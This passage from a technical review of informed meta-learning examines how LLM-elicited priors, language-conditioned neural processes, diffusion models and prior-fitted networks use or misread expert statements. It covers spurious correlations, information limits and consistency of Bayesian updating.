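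*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) gives the user more to examine by prompting the model for at least two sets of priors, with its reasons for each and its confidence in them.

### When an elicited prior helps

An uninformative prior is an easy baseline to beat. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared elicited priors with the strongest conventional ones, which centre every coefficient on zero and let the data determine how tightly. The study used a fixed rule to select 18 outside problems and obtained the priors from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. With 20 training examples, the elicited priors clearly reduced prediction error on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and increased it on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four used synthetic data whose descriptions did not match how the data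 were generated.

Much of the error in the priors arose because the language models tended to report the effect of each feature alone, while a regression coefficient measures the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. Suppose a regression predicts house price from size and local income, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, and that the correct coefficients are 0.5 for size and 0.1 for income. On its own, income predicts price with a slope of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. A prior centred on 0.5 for income would count much of the effect of size twice. An expert might easily approve this prior, because 0.5 is the correct slope for income alone.

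Asking a language model the same question again does not improve accuracy much. In Zou and Liu's tests, errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated requests, paraphrases and models from two companies, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Anyone who treats those answers as 20 independent opinions will therefore be too confident in mistakes that the answers share.

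The stated standard deviations were unreliable too. Depending on the problem, the models' 95% intervals contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients. A result in Zou and Liu's paper shows why this matters. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features, a prior whose centre is wrong by δ improves on using no prior only while

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

When σ is 1 and the prior's centre is wrong by 0.5, a prior with a stated standard deviation τ of 0.1 helps with up to four examples and does harm with five or more. If τ is 0.4 instead, the prior never does harm on average. A user who can't judge whether the centre is right can therefore prevent much of the damage by widening the prior. In a test with deliberately random coefficients, Zou and Liu set the width from the data, which cut the harm to about a quarter.

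They also tested which words the language model relied on by keeping the column names and shuffling the one-line descriptions, so that each column had another column's description. On 17 of 28 problems, the prior hardly changed, because the model followed the names. Where the names were meaningless, such as X1 to X8, it followed the wrong descriptions. So if an expert explains that a column does not mean what its name suggests, the model may ignore the explanation. With an explicit prior, the expert can at least see whether the coefficient has changed.

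None of this shows how often people would notice a bad prior. Zou and Liu used no human subjects, and Capstick and colleagues took their three expert facts from their own earlier study. Reading a prior is practical only for small models, and Zou and Liu's problems had four to ten features. The expert's knowledge also has to fit the parameters the model already has, as with ACE's histograms.

### An offset that nobody can read

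A system can also translate a statement into numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi (2026), in *From Trajectories to Instructions*, do this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The agent's policy is the network that chooses its actions. Their method, LA-MAML, adjusts the policy's starting weights θ to suit a written instruction K:

θ′ = θ + δf(K)

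A fixed sentence encoder turns the instruction into a vector. A second network, trained together with θ, turns that vector into an offset for the policy's weights. This is close to the informed version of MAML, with i(K) = θ + δf(K), where δ is the step size, but it takes no gradient step on data from the new task, so the agent can start as soon as it has the instruction.

Singla and colleagues tested the method in BabyAI, a grid world where instructions tell an agent to find objects or open doors. On new tasks, LA-MAML needed the fewest steps on average in all seven environments, though its lead was negligible in the easiest. In one door-opening environment it took 204 steps, compared with 561 for ordinary MAML and 463 for a policy that received the instruction as input but did not use meta-learning.

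When the researchers removed the offset, the number of steps in that environment rose from 194 to 451 in a separate run. This shows that the trained policy depends on the offset, but it is weaker evidence that the offset carries the meaning of the instruction. LA-MAML never trains θ without an offset, and part of the offset may be the same for every task. Giving the agent another task's instruction would be a better test, but Singla and colleagues don't report doing this.

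Singla and colleagues describe the adaptation as "interpretable". The instruction is interpretable, but the offset is a long list of changes to network weights. If the network mistook a red door for a blue one, nobody could find the mistake in that list, and an overseer would discover it only by watching the agent go to the wrong door. In the infection study, by contrast, the prior for night waking is a mean and a standard deviation, which a nurse could question before the model made any prediction. The BabyAI instructions also follow templates, and Singla and colleagues leave incomplete or noisy language to future work.

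### How much a statement can convey

Even a perfect reader can't recover what a statement leaves out. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) calculate the resulting loss in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*. In their model, a user who knows the task writes a prompt, and the system converts the prompt into an internal representation Z and produces its answer from Z alone.

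One of their examples is a patient whose pain has a severity between 0 and 1 and who reports it on a ten-point scale. Each report covers an interval of width 0.1, so the best single guess is the midpoint. If the right prediction is a Gaussian centred on the true severity with standard deviation σ, and the system predicts an equally wide Gaussian centred on the midpoint, the average divergence is 0.1²/(24σ²), however many patients the system has learned from. This is a negligible 0.04 nats when σ is 0.1, but 4.2 nats when σ is 0.01. In the second case, a system that spread its prediction over the whole interval would lose only about 1.1 nats. Spreading the prediction therefore avoids most of the loss, but it doesn't recover the detail that the scale leaves out.

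The general theorem makes three assumptions. A share α of all tasks belongs to a family of K equally likely tasks. These tasks differ so much that any answer given to two of them has an average divergence of at least δ from the right ones. And Z carries at most B nats of information about which task in the family the user means. The average loss is then at least

αδ [1 − (B + log 2) / log K]

or zero if the bracket is negative. The bracket is a form of Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how well anyone can identify one of K possibilities from limited information.

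Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks. One answer on a ten-point scale carries at most log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of information, so the loss is at least 0.57δ. A second, independent answer on the same scale lowers this bound to 0.23δ. A third removes it, because three ten-point answers can distinguish 1,000 tasks.

Mguni and colleagues conclude that language models can't be universal problem solvers through prompting alone. The result limits expert statements less than this suggests, because a few sentences can distinguish far more than 1,000 tasks. In practice, the limit is more likely to be what the expert knows and thinks to write down. Readings from the task also count towards B if the system can use them. The argument applies equally to any reader, including an INP or a human colleague. It is the counterpart of the earlier result that a true statement helps by as much as the information it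 gives the learner about the output. If an expert would write the same sentence for two tasks, no improvement in the mapping can separate them, and the right response is a prior wide enough to cover both.

A second theorem concerns systems that understand the task but are not allowed to give the right answer. For example, if a patient needs urgent care with probability 0.8 and a safety rule stops the system from stating a probability above 0.5, the loss is at least 0.19 nats, whatever the doctor writes in the prompt.

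### Beliefs nobody stated and data the model has seen

A language model adds assumptions that the expert never stated. When Requeima and colleagues described the data in a prompt as monthly rainfall in Singapore, the forecasts followed the city's seasons, which the prompt had not mentioned. They count access to such knowledge as a benefit, and it often is. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar object to column names because the user can't foresee their effect, and the same objection can be made to the word "Singapore".

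Some of the model's assumptions may be wrong or prejudiced. Capstick and colleagues suggest giving an uninformative prior to any feature where bias is a concern, which is easy when the prior is explicit. They also suggest using the data to choose between the elicited prior and an uninformative one. Zou and Liu point out that a prior with the same bias as the data will pass such checks. A more drastic remedy is to remove the names and descriptions. When Zou and Liu did so, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same neutral prior for every coefficient, so the useful assumptions were lost along with the unwanted ones. If the language model is itself the learner, a user can delete the text from the prompt but has no list of the model's assumptions about the rest.

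The other objection is that the model may have seen the test data in training. The house prices in Requeima and colleagues' test, for example, came partly from public sources that predate the models. In later studies, Williams and colleagues favoured data recorded after the models' training ended, and Capstick and colleagues used their private infection records. Zou and Liu collected 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the model that supplied the priors had been trained. With 20 examples, the elicited prior gave 5.8% lower prediction error than the best conventional prior, but with 100 examples the advantage was gone.

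Zou and Liu also wrote three new problems based on known formulas in physics and economics, without showing the formulas to the model. The model gave every relevant coefficient the right sign and every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but it often got the sizes of the relevant ones wrong. Memorised rows can't explain these results, though the model may still have used general facts from its training data, such as larger homes costing more. This is no drawback for a user who only wants a good prediction, but it makes the expert's contribution harder to measure, because the model may already encode what the expert states, as GPT-3.5-turbo did about infections and night waking.

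## How the mapping misreads true statements

An INP learns what tends to be true of a task when an expert writes a given statement. This works as long as new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. When they don't, the network can take a true statement to imply things the expert never intended. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated this with a variant of the sine test in which slope and frequency were correlated during training.

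### A slope that nobody stated

This variant uses functions of the form f(x) = ax + sin(bx), without the height c. In training, the slope a has mean 0 and variance 1, the frequency b has mean 3 and variance 2, and their covariance is σ. The experimenters built six collections of training tasks, with σ rising from 0 to 1.4 and the correlation from 0 to 0.99. They trained one INP and one plain neural process (NP) on each collection. Every statement gave the true value of either a or b. In the test tasks, a and b were independent. The table shows the average log-likelihood on those tasks, where higher is better.

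| Correlation in training | INP, 0 readings | NP, 0 readings | INP, 1 reading | NP, 1 reading | INP, 10 readings | NP, 10 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −139 | −209 | −99 | −102 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.21 | −174 | −197 | −73 | −120 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.42 | −266 | −222 | −95 | −109 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.64 | −356 | −214 | −108 | −160 | −6 | −18 |
| 0.85 | −796 | −322 | −234 | −200 | −81 | −71 |
| 0.99 | −1367 | −411 | −831 | −527 | −343 | −325 |

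Without readings, the true statement helps the INP when the correlation is 0. At correlations of 0.42 and above, the INP does worse with the statement than the plain NP does without one, and at 0.99 the INP's predictions collapse. A single reading is enough to put the INP ahead again at 0.42 and 0.64, but it stays behind at 0.85 and above.

The cause can be worked out by hand. When two quantities are jointly Gaussian, learning one of them shifts and narrows the distribution of the other. Here, a learner that knows b should expect the slope to follow

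a | b ~ N( (σ/2)(b − 3), 1 − σ²/2 )

With σ = 1.4 and the statement "b is 5", the slope has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.02 (a standard deviation of 0.14). The expert said nothing about the slope, but even an exact learner would be nearly certain that it lies between 1.1 and 1.7. This is correct for the training tasks, where almost every function with b near 5 had a slope in that range. In the test tasks, the slopes of functions with b = 5 average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

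If the true slope is 0, the learner's prediction at x = 2 is too high by 2.8, and its standard deviation, including noise, is only 0.35. It gives a point on the true curve a log-density of −32.5. A learner that took the statement to be about frequency alone would give −1.6, and a learner given no statement would give roughly −1.7.

By Bayes' theorem, the informed prior is proportional to p(K|f) p(f). The first factor describes how experts talk about functions. It is the same in training and testing, and for the statement "b is 5" it carries no information about the slope. The error comes from the second factor, the distribution of functions, which determines the conclusion about the slope and has changed since training. With an explicit model, an engineer could replace p(f) and keep p(K|f). An INP learns only their product, which reflects what the statement predicts in the training tasks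 rather than what it means, so an engineer cannot correct one factor and keep the other.

This calculation explains the collapse at 0.99 better than the losses at moderate correlations. If ρ is the correlation, an exact learner that relied on it would pay an average price, in predicting the unstated parameter, of

½ log(1 − ρ²) + ρ²/(1 − ρ²)

The penalty is 0.12 nats at a correlation of 0.42, 0.42 nats at 0.64, 1.9 nats at 0.85 and 47 nats at 0.99. At a correlation of 0.42, the penalty is small compared with the value of knowing the frequency, so an exact learner should still gain overall. The INP did not, so it misread the statement more than the correlation warranted. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suspect that it overfitted to the correlation. Each row of the table is also based on only one trained network of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

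The last two columns need a different explanation. At a correlation of 0.99, ten readings should largely correct the slope. An exact learner given b would put about 87% of the weight on the readings and 13% on the prior. The INP still scores −343, but the plain NP, which received no statement, scores −325. Most of the remaining loss therefore comes from functions that neither network was trained on.

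Real collections of tasks contain many such links. Clear winter nights in Alaska tend to be colder than cloudy ones, so a network that learned from Alaskan forecasts may lower its curves when a forecast includes the word "clear". In Lisbon in July, the same word goes with hot afternoons, so a forecaster there could write a correct forecast and get a curve that is too cold.

### The same error in image generators

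Conditional diffusion models, which generate images to match a description, make the same kind of mistake. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained such models on three sets of coloured handwritten digits. In the first, all pairs of digit and colour were equally common. In the second, all pairs occurred but some were rarer than others, and in the third, some were missing. The researchers then requested every possible pair, either by giving the model the digit and colour together or by combining what it had learned about each separately. A classifier checked whether the images had the right attributes.

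| Pairs in training | Digit and colour given together | Separate effects combined |
|---|---|---|
| all, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| all, unequally common | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| some missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

In the middle row, the model produces the right image when it receives the full description, but it has learned to associate "4" alone with the colours in which fours usually appeared. This matches the INP's error about the slope and suggests that a complete statement is safer than a partial one, although experts can seldom give a complete one.

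Gaudi and colleagues propose a training penalty that pushes the model to treat the attributes as independent. The penalty improved the images considerably, but someone has to know in advance which attributes should be independent.

Another remedy is to give rare combinations more weight. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026) weight each training example by p(label)/p(label | attributes) while they fine-tune an existing model. They tested this on extremely rare combinations in two synthetic datasets. The median distance between generated and true samples fell from 4.79 to 3.66 on the harder dataset and hardly changed on the easier one (0.73 to 0.72).

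They also tried classifier-free guidance, a common technique that makes a generator follow its conditions more strongly. It reduced the distance on the harder dataset to 4.08 but doubled it on the easier one, to 1.56, because it pulled the samples towards combinations frequent in training. So a developer who finds that statements have too little effect on a model may make this problem worse by strengthening their influence.

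Weighting also fails when a and b are very strongly correlated. In the sine test, making them independent means giving a function with a = 0 and b = 5 a weight of p(a)/p(a|b). This weight is 1.13 at a correlation of 0.42 but about 3 × 10²⁰ at 0.99. At 0.99, such functions are so rare that no realistic training set would contain one to weight.

### Too few tasks, or too many kinds of statement

A network trained on too few tasks can also misread statements, even when the training and test tasks come from the same source. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the original sine test with between 25 and 1,000 training tasks. With 50 or more, statements improved predictions on new tasks. With 25, the INP did worse than the plain NP, an effect they call "knowledge overfitting".

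One likely reason is that with 25 tasks, hardly any two statements are alike. The network can then treat "b is 2.5" as a label for one particular task and reproduce the rest of that task's curve, including its slope and height. Chance correlations may also contribute. Among 25 tasks with independent parameters, the measured correlation between slope and frequency typically differs from zero by about 0.2, compared with 0.03 among 1,000 tasks. But the INP still did better than the plain NP at a correlation of 0.21, so chance correlations are probably not the main cause.

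The number of tasks a network needs also depends on how many kinds of statement it has to learn. In a further test, one INP trained on statements about b only, a second on statements about a or b, and a third on statements about a, b or c. All three then received the true value of b for each test task. The table shows the percentage improvement over the plain NP, averaged over different numbers of readings.

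| Training tasks | Statements about b | About a or b | About a, b or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83.5 | 67.5 | 57.5 |
| 100 | 79.1 | 54.7 | 26.5 |
| 50 | 39.7 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| 25 | −8.5 | −18.7 | −5.6 |

With 100 or 500 tasks, the same fact about b helps less if the network also had to learn other kinds of statement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute this to the network having to tell the different meanings apart. Much of it may simply be due to having fewer training examples about b. With 100 tasks and three kinds of statement, only about 33 tasks have a statement about b, and the third network's gain of 26.5% lies between the first network's results with 25 and 50 tasks. In the bottom two rows, the network with three kinds of statement instead does slightly better than the one with two.

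Either way, the finding matters for prose forecasts, which can mention lows, highs, their times, wind, cloud and much else, and so contain many more kinds of statement than this test does. The INP for Alaska probably worked with 507 days of data because its language encoder, RoBERTa, already placed sentences with similar meanings close together. An encoder that had not been trained on English would presumably need far more.

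Kobalczyk and van der Schaar advise developers to compare an INP with an uninformed baseline on held-out tasks before using it. This is good advice because it would expose knowledge overfitting, but it would not expose the error about the slope if the held-out tasks came from the same collection. Those tasks would have the same correlation, so the INP's guess about the slope would be right and would look like a benefit of the statement. The developer needs held-out tasks without that correlation, and someone must suspect the correlation before they can look for such tasks.

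### How a true fact can strengthen a shortcut

In the examples so far, the stated fact occurred together with another property of the function. McConnell describes a subtler case, in which a statement leads the model to rely on a misleading feature that the statement is unrelated to. The motivation comes from medical imaging, where studies have found that models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays respond to regions outside the lungs. A medical device visible in a scan, for instance, can reveal which hospital took it. Such a feature is a nuisance variable, meaning that it affects the image but its link with the disease varies between hospitals.

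In McConnell's causal model, the learner must predict y, such as whether a patient is ill, from x, such as a scan. The scan depends on y, on the nuisance variable z and on the task, while the statement K depends only on the task. The environment, such as the hospital, determines how z relates to y. K gives information about z only once the scan is known, because K and z both help to explain what the scan shows. If K accounts for part of the image, the rest reveals z more clearly.

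Suppose the brightness of a scan is x = b + z, where z is 1 for a portable scanner and 0 for a fixed one. The baseline b depends on the disease under study and varies so widely that brightness alone does not reveal the scanner. Half of the patients are ill. In the training hospital, 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones are scanned with the portable scanner. Without b, a learner can't identify the scanner, so it predicts illness with a probability of 0.5. If an expert states b, the learner can subtract it from the brightness to identify the scanner, and predict a probability of 0.9 for the portable scanner or 0.1 for the fixed one. Its average log-likelihood in the training hospital rises from −0.69 to −0.33.

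In a second hospital, staff use the portable scanner for 10% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. The learner without b still scores −0.69, but the learner with b now scores −2.08. The expert's statement is true in both hospitals and is not about scanners. It lowers the score because it lets the learner use the scanner type as a clue, which is now misleading.

### The Gaussian experiment

McConnell tested the argument on simulated data. The outcome y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The nuisance z is Gaussian, with a mean of e when y is 1 and −e when y is 0. The model sees two numbers:

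x₁ = b + 3y − z + noise with a variance of 9

x₂ = b + 3y + z + noise with a variance of 0.01

The baseline b varies between tasks, from −2 to 2, and the statement gives its true value. Adding x₁ and x₂ cancels z, but the sum contains all of the noise in x₁. Using x₂ alone avoids that noise but does not cancel z. In training, e is 0.5, so z is a useful predictor. In the new environment, e is −0.9, so z predicts in the opposite direction.

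The table shows the loss, averaged over ten training runs, for different numbers of labelled examples in the context set. Lower loss is better. RIME (Robustly Informed Meta Learning) is McConnell's proposed remedy, and its "critic" is part of the training process described below.

| Model | Training environment, 3 examples | New environment, 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NP | −64.8 | 205 | 194 | 162 | 143 |
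| INP with b | −104 | 288 | 216 | 154 | 105 |
| RIME, no statement | 32.1 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| RIME with b, critic without b | 20.7 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| RIME with b, critic with b | 16.9 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 41.2 | 41.2 |

McConnell calls these figures cross-entropy, but some are negative, which is impossible for the cross-entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The scale is therefore unclear, and only comparisons between the figures are safe.

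In the training environment, stating b helps the INP. In the new environment, it raises the loss from 205 to 288 with three examples and from 194 to 216 with five, but lowers the loss with ten or more. The harm is therefore confined to cases with very few examples, which are the cases informed meta-learning is intended for.

The causal argument explains only part of this result. If z has a variance of 1 (McConnell's formula leaves it out), an exact learner with no labelled examples gives x₂ about 2.7 times as much weight when it knows b as when it doesn't, which is the greater reliance on the nuisance that McConnell predicts. But knowing b also removes a real source of uncertainty, so the exact learner would still classify about 84% of cases correctly in the new environment, compared with 69% without b. The INP's losses with three and five examples are therefore probably partly due to the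 network's own errors, such as excessive confidence. In the scanner example, by contrast, the causal effect alone is enough to cause the harm.

### Training a model to ignore the nuisance

The INP's statements can specify what it should use but not what it should ignore. RIME changes INP training in two ways to add this second kind of knowledge, which the developer supplies during training by recording z for every training example.

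1. Each example gets a weight of p(y)/p(y|z), so that examples in which z points the wrong way count for more. In the weighted data, z no longer predicts y.
2. A separate network converts x into a new representation r(x), and training penalises any information about z in it. The critic, another network, estimates how much information remains. In the Gaussian experiment, the ideal representation is x₁ + x₂.

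The weights alone are not enough, because x mixes the effects of y and z. A network can still infer z from x and use it to interpret the rest.

The table shows why the critic needs the statement too. Training never removes z completely, and knowing b helps the network recover what is left. When the critic didn't receive b, stating b raised RIME's prediction loss in the new environment from 43.8 to 51.5. A critic that also received b could detect and penalise this leak, and the loss with b fell to 40.8. The problem nearly disappeared when McConnell supplied the ideal representation directly.

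RIME does much worse than the INP in the training environment, with a loss of 16.9 against −104, because it gives up a clue that works there. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the environment is to change. RIME also requires someone to identify the nuisance and record it throughout the training data, although the finished model doesn't need it. Unlike many other methods, it doesn't require data from several environments. All the evidence comes from simulated Gaussian data, and McConnell leaves real data with more complex relationships to future work.

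*Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* instead describes each task by a short vector and uses it to set the task's prior, so tasks with similar vectors get similar priors. The vectors can summarise either correlations in a task's data or estimated causal relationships. In a simulation, correlation vectors gave the best predictions when new tasks resembled the training tasks. As new tasks became less similar, those predictions became worse and more erratic, while predictions based on causal vectors remained stable.

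That simulation gave the model the true causal vectors, but on real health records from the UK Biobank, the researchers had to estimate them. They scored heart attack predictions by the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it. A model that learned from this task alone scored 0.704. Causal vectors from a larger reference dataset raised the score to 0.714. When the new task's vector came from a simulated expert's comparisons with earlier diseases, the score was 0.693, slightly worse than learning from the task alone. So causal knowledge can protect against misleading correlations, but errors in conveying it can cancel the benefit.

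### Statements unlike those in training

What a network has to do with a new statement depends on what is new about it. The INP handled new values of b in the earlier test. A network should also be able to handle new wording for a familiar fact if the language encoder maps the old and new wordings to similar vectors.

New combinations of familiar facts are harder. The image generator had seen every digit and every colour, but when some pairs of digit and colour were missing from training, only a third of its images matched the requested pair. That figure is an average over all pairs, including those it had seen, so it must have done even worse on the unseen ones. Similarly, "the slope is 0 and the frequency is 5" is a new combination for an INP trained on data where slope and frequency had a correlation of 0.99, even though both values are common on their own.

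A new kind of statement is harder still because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue, it should also imply a new kind of function. Suppose an expert tells the INP from the sine test that the function is a parabola. No function in its training tasks was a parabola, so the statement has zero probability under all of them, and Bayes' theorem gives 0/0. For an exact learner, this undefined result would show that its assumptions had failed. The INP gives no such warning, because its encoder turns any input of the right format into a vector, and its decoder turns that vector into curves that may look reasonable.

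The argument has a gap, because a finite training set can't include everything that experts might write about familiar functions. "The curve is higher at the end than at the start" is true of many sine waves with a positive slope, but an INP trained only on statements giving values of a, b and c has never been trained on a statement like this, even though the function is ordinary. A larger and more varied collection of statements would help, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that a network can't learn a general mapping without such variety. They suggest using language models to write the extra statements. These would cover more meanings but could also introduce new correlations, since a language model that writes about cold days may often mention snow.

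### Limits that the curves can cross

Some statements ought to rule out certain predictions altogether, but in the Alaskan test the INP's curves sometimes went outside the stated range.

The network's design makes this hard to avoid. Each curve starts with a z drawn from a Gaussian, which is unbounded, and the decoder adds another Gaussian for every reading. If the stated maximum is 4 °C and the decoder predicts 3 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, temperatures above the maximum get a probability of 16%.

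The training score also does little to discourage small violations. A prediction that puts a share q of its probability above the limit, and is otherwise correct, loses −log(1 − q) nats compared with one that respects the limit. That is 0.05 nats for a share of 5% and 0.01 for 1%. A prediction that stays too far below the limit can lose many nats when the temperature comes close to the maximum. Training therefore favours predictions that mostly respect the limit but sometimes cross it. This compromise is sensible for average accuracy, but not for a user who needs the limit to hold, such as a pharmacist whose vaccines must not freeze.

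Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that informed meta-learning can't guarantee correctness as a hand-built model can, and they recommend the hand-built model where one is available. In the sine test, an exact Bayesian regression can hold b at precisely 2.5. It took 8.6 seconds per task, compared with less than 0.004 seconds for the INP after about 20 minutes of training. For the temperatures, an engineer could discard every sampled curve that goes above 4 °C, but this works only for kinds of limits that someone has anticipated and written a check for. "Rather mild for the time of year" also rules out some curves, but no simple program can identify them.

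## Whether the model holds a prior that can be interpreted

An engineer who discards every sampled curve above 4 °C corrects the informed prior's output without changing the prior itself. The engineer has little alternative with an INP, because the network contains no list of functions and their probabilities. So it is not obvious what "the model's prior given K" refers to. It could be something definite inside the network that a person might examine and compare with the statement, or a convenient description of the curves the network produces.

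### What can be computed

When an INP has a statement but no readings, its encoder outputs 128 means and 128 standard deviations for z. Together with the decoder, these define a distribution over functions. In this limited sense the model holds a definite informed prior. Anyone who has the weights can print out the 256 numbers, but a reader can't interpret them until the decoder has turned samples of z into curves.

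The fall in entropy from p(f) to p(f|K) would be a natural single measure of how far a statement K narrowed the range of functions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar can't calculate it, so they plot uncertainty one input at a time, which leaves out how outputs at different inputs depend on each other. Suppose one model assigns equal probability to 4 °C all afternoon and 12 °C all afternoon, while another assigns equal probability to 4 °C and 12 °C independently at each of six hours. Both have an uncertainty of 0.69 nats at any single hour. Over the whole afternoon, the first model still has 0.69 nats, because only two sequences of temperatures are possible, while the second has 4.16 nats, because 64 sequences are possible.

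Sampled curves do show this difference, and a person can use them to estimate the probability of any property that can be checked on a curve. If 100 of 1,000 sampled curves peak before noon, the informed prior gives an early peak a probability of 10%, give or take a percentage point. Samples are much less useful for showing that the model has ruled something out, because a kind of curve with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among 1,000 samples.

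### Comparison with exact Bayesian regression

In the sine test, a conventional method can calculate what the INP only approximates. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave a Bayesian regression the true formula, noise level and ranges of a, b and c, along with the value of any parameter in K. They estimated the other parameters with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard way to sample from a posterior that has no simple formula.

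Giving the INP a statement of knowledge improved its predictions a great deal, but they still fell noticeably short of this standard. The INP was more than 2,000 times faster per task, though, so the time it saves makes up for its training time after about 140 tasks.

A lower score could mean that the INP has the wrong prior or that it updates the right prior badly. With no readings, only the prior can cause a lower score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that, when neither method had a statement, the INP fell behind mainly as the amount of data grew. This suggests that much of the problem is in the update, which fits the known tendency of neural processes to underfit their context points. If so, someone who inspected the INP's prior and found it reasonable would still not know what the model would predict from ten readings.

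### Whether the predictions come from one distribution

A learner that really held one distribution over functions would reach the same conclusion however someone divided up the evidence. For the temperatures y₁ at noon and y₂ at five o'clock, probability theory requires

p(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁) = p(y₂) p(y₁ | y₂)

The learner may predict both temperatures together, or predict one, observe it and then predict the other, and the results must agree.

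An INP meets half of this requirement by design. With a fixed statement and context set, all its predictions come from the same curves, so adding a forecast for five o'clock does not change the one for noon. But when a new reading arrives, the encoder computes a new Gaussian from scratch, and this may not match the update that the old Gaussian implies.

In the weather station example, the five o'clock reading should raise the probability of the climbing curve from 0.1 to 0.77. If the network instead returns 0.5, its outputs before and after the reading do not belong to a single distribution. Working backwards from 0.5 gives a prior probability of 0.03 for the climbing curve, whereas the curves sampled before the reading gave 0.1, and neither prior explains both outputs.

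In *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, Young (2026) studied how large such disagreements can be in conditional neural processes, the simpler kind without z. Their joint prediction treats the noon and five o'clock temperatures as independent, so observing one should not change the forecast for the other. But adding the noon reading to the context set does change the five o'clock forecast. Young defines the gap as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts with and without the extra reading.

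For a network whose predicted mean depends linearly on the pooled context vector and whose predicted standard deviation σ is constant, the gap is

‖W(x)ᵀ(h − r_C)‖² / (2σ²(n + 1)²)

Here r_C is the average of the vectors for the n existing readings, h is the vector for the new one, and W(x) is the decoder's weights at input x. The new reading moves the average by (h − r_C)/(n + 1). The predicted mean moves in proportion, and the divergence grows with the square of that movement. Young extends the 1/n² rate to a broad class of nonlinear decoders and constructs a network that reaches this limit, which proves that no faster rate holds in general. If σ and the maximum sizes of W and h are all 1, the worst-case gap is 0.125 nats with three readings, 0.017 with ten and 0.0002 with a hundred. Simulations with very small networks matched these rates, and randomly chosen context sets produced gaps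 well below the worst case.

Young concludes that the inconsistency is negligible for moderate context sets and most severe below ten readings, which is where informed meta-learning has most to offer. This holds for one extra reading, but small gaps accumulate over many. In Young's worst-case network, a hundred readings of one sign followed by a hundred of the other move the forecast by 0.5 nats, although the joint prediction implies that it should not move.

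The measure also doesn't show whether the change in the forecast was correct. A network that ignored all new readings would have a gap of zero, as Young acknowledges. An exact learner that estimates a constant from noisy readings also changes its forecast less with each one, at the same 1/n² rate. A shrinking gap therefore shows that the forecasts settle down, but not whether they settle on the values Bayes' theorem gives. Young leaves neural processes with a latent z, such as the INP, to future work. For an INP, one could measure the error directly by drawing many curves from the informed prior, weighting each by the probability it gives the reading, and comparing the result with the network's posterior. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not report this comparison.

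### How closely prior-fitted networks follow their prior

Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) allow a more favourable test, because their prior exists outside the network as a program that generates tasks. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons why a PFN's prediction may be wrong. Real tasks may differ from those the program generates, a small context set may leave the answer uncertain even for an exact learner, or the network may fail to compute what its prior and the data imply. The paper calls this last failure amortization error, and it is the only one of the three that bears on whether the network's behaviour matches the prior its developers wrote.

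To measure it, they needed a realistic prior for which they could still compute a good reference answer. They kept the part of the generator of TabICL, a current PFN, that produces the input columns, and replaced the part that produces the labels with a small neural network with random weights and two layers of 16 units. They then trained a PFN on this prior and compared it with MCMC, running 24 chains for each task. Earlier comparisons had used simpler problems, and in some of them the MCMC reference had predicted worse than the PFN being evaluated.

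The PFN came very close to the reference at all context sizes. The remaining error was concentrated on a small share of inputs. It appeared mainly in small context sets when training used all context sizes equally often, and in large ones when training favoured small sets.

No reference answer exists for the full generators behind commercial PFNs, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks on the same generator with different random seeds and data. If each had computed the exact posterior, they would all have agreed. More training data steadily reduced the error due to limited data, by a factor of 30 to 50, but the networks' disagreement levelled off after about 10,000 training datasets. Between then and the end of training, the share of real test cases on which two networks chose different answers fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one design and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Averaging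 the predictions of eight full-size networks beat their mean individual performance on all 51 datasets in one benchmark.

A PFN's written prior is therefore a good guide to most of its predictions, but a poor one in cases the prior makes rare. It is doubtful that an INP matches a prior as closely. The PFNs were trained on a practically unlimited supply of tasks, while the INP for Alaska was not, and there is no written prior for Alaskan days to compare its predictions with. An INP may also depart from the prior when given an unusual statement, as a PFN does when given a rare input.

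When a model has no written prior, its training tasks may not show which prior best describes its behaviour. Hülskamp and colleagues cite experiments on linear regression in which transformers trained on a few tasks predicted as if only those tasks were possible. With enough variety in training, transformers instead predicted as if any task of the same general type were possible, including ones they had never seen. These transformers are more useful, but the prior that best describes their behaviour is not the distribution they trained on. Hülskamp and colleagues also cite a test in which large language models violated a property of every Bayesian forecast, so a prior may describe those models even less well.

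### Mechanisms instead of priors

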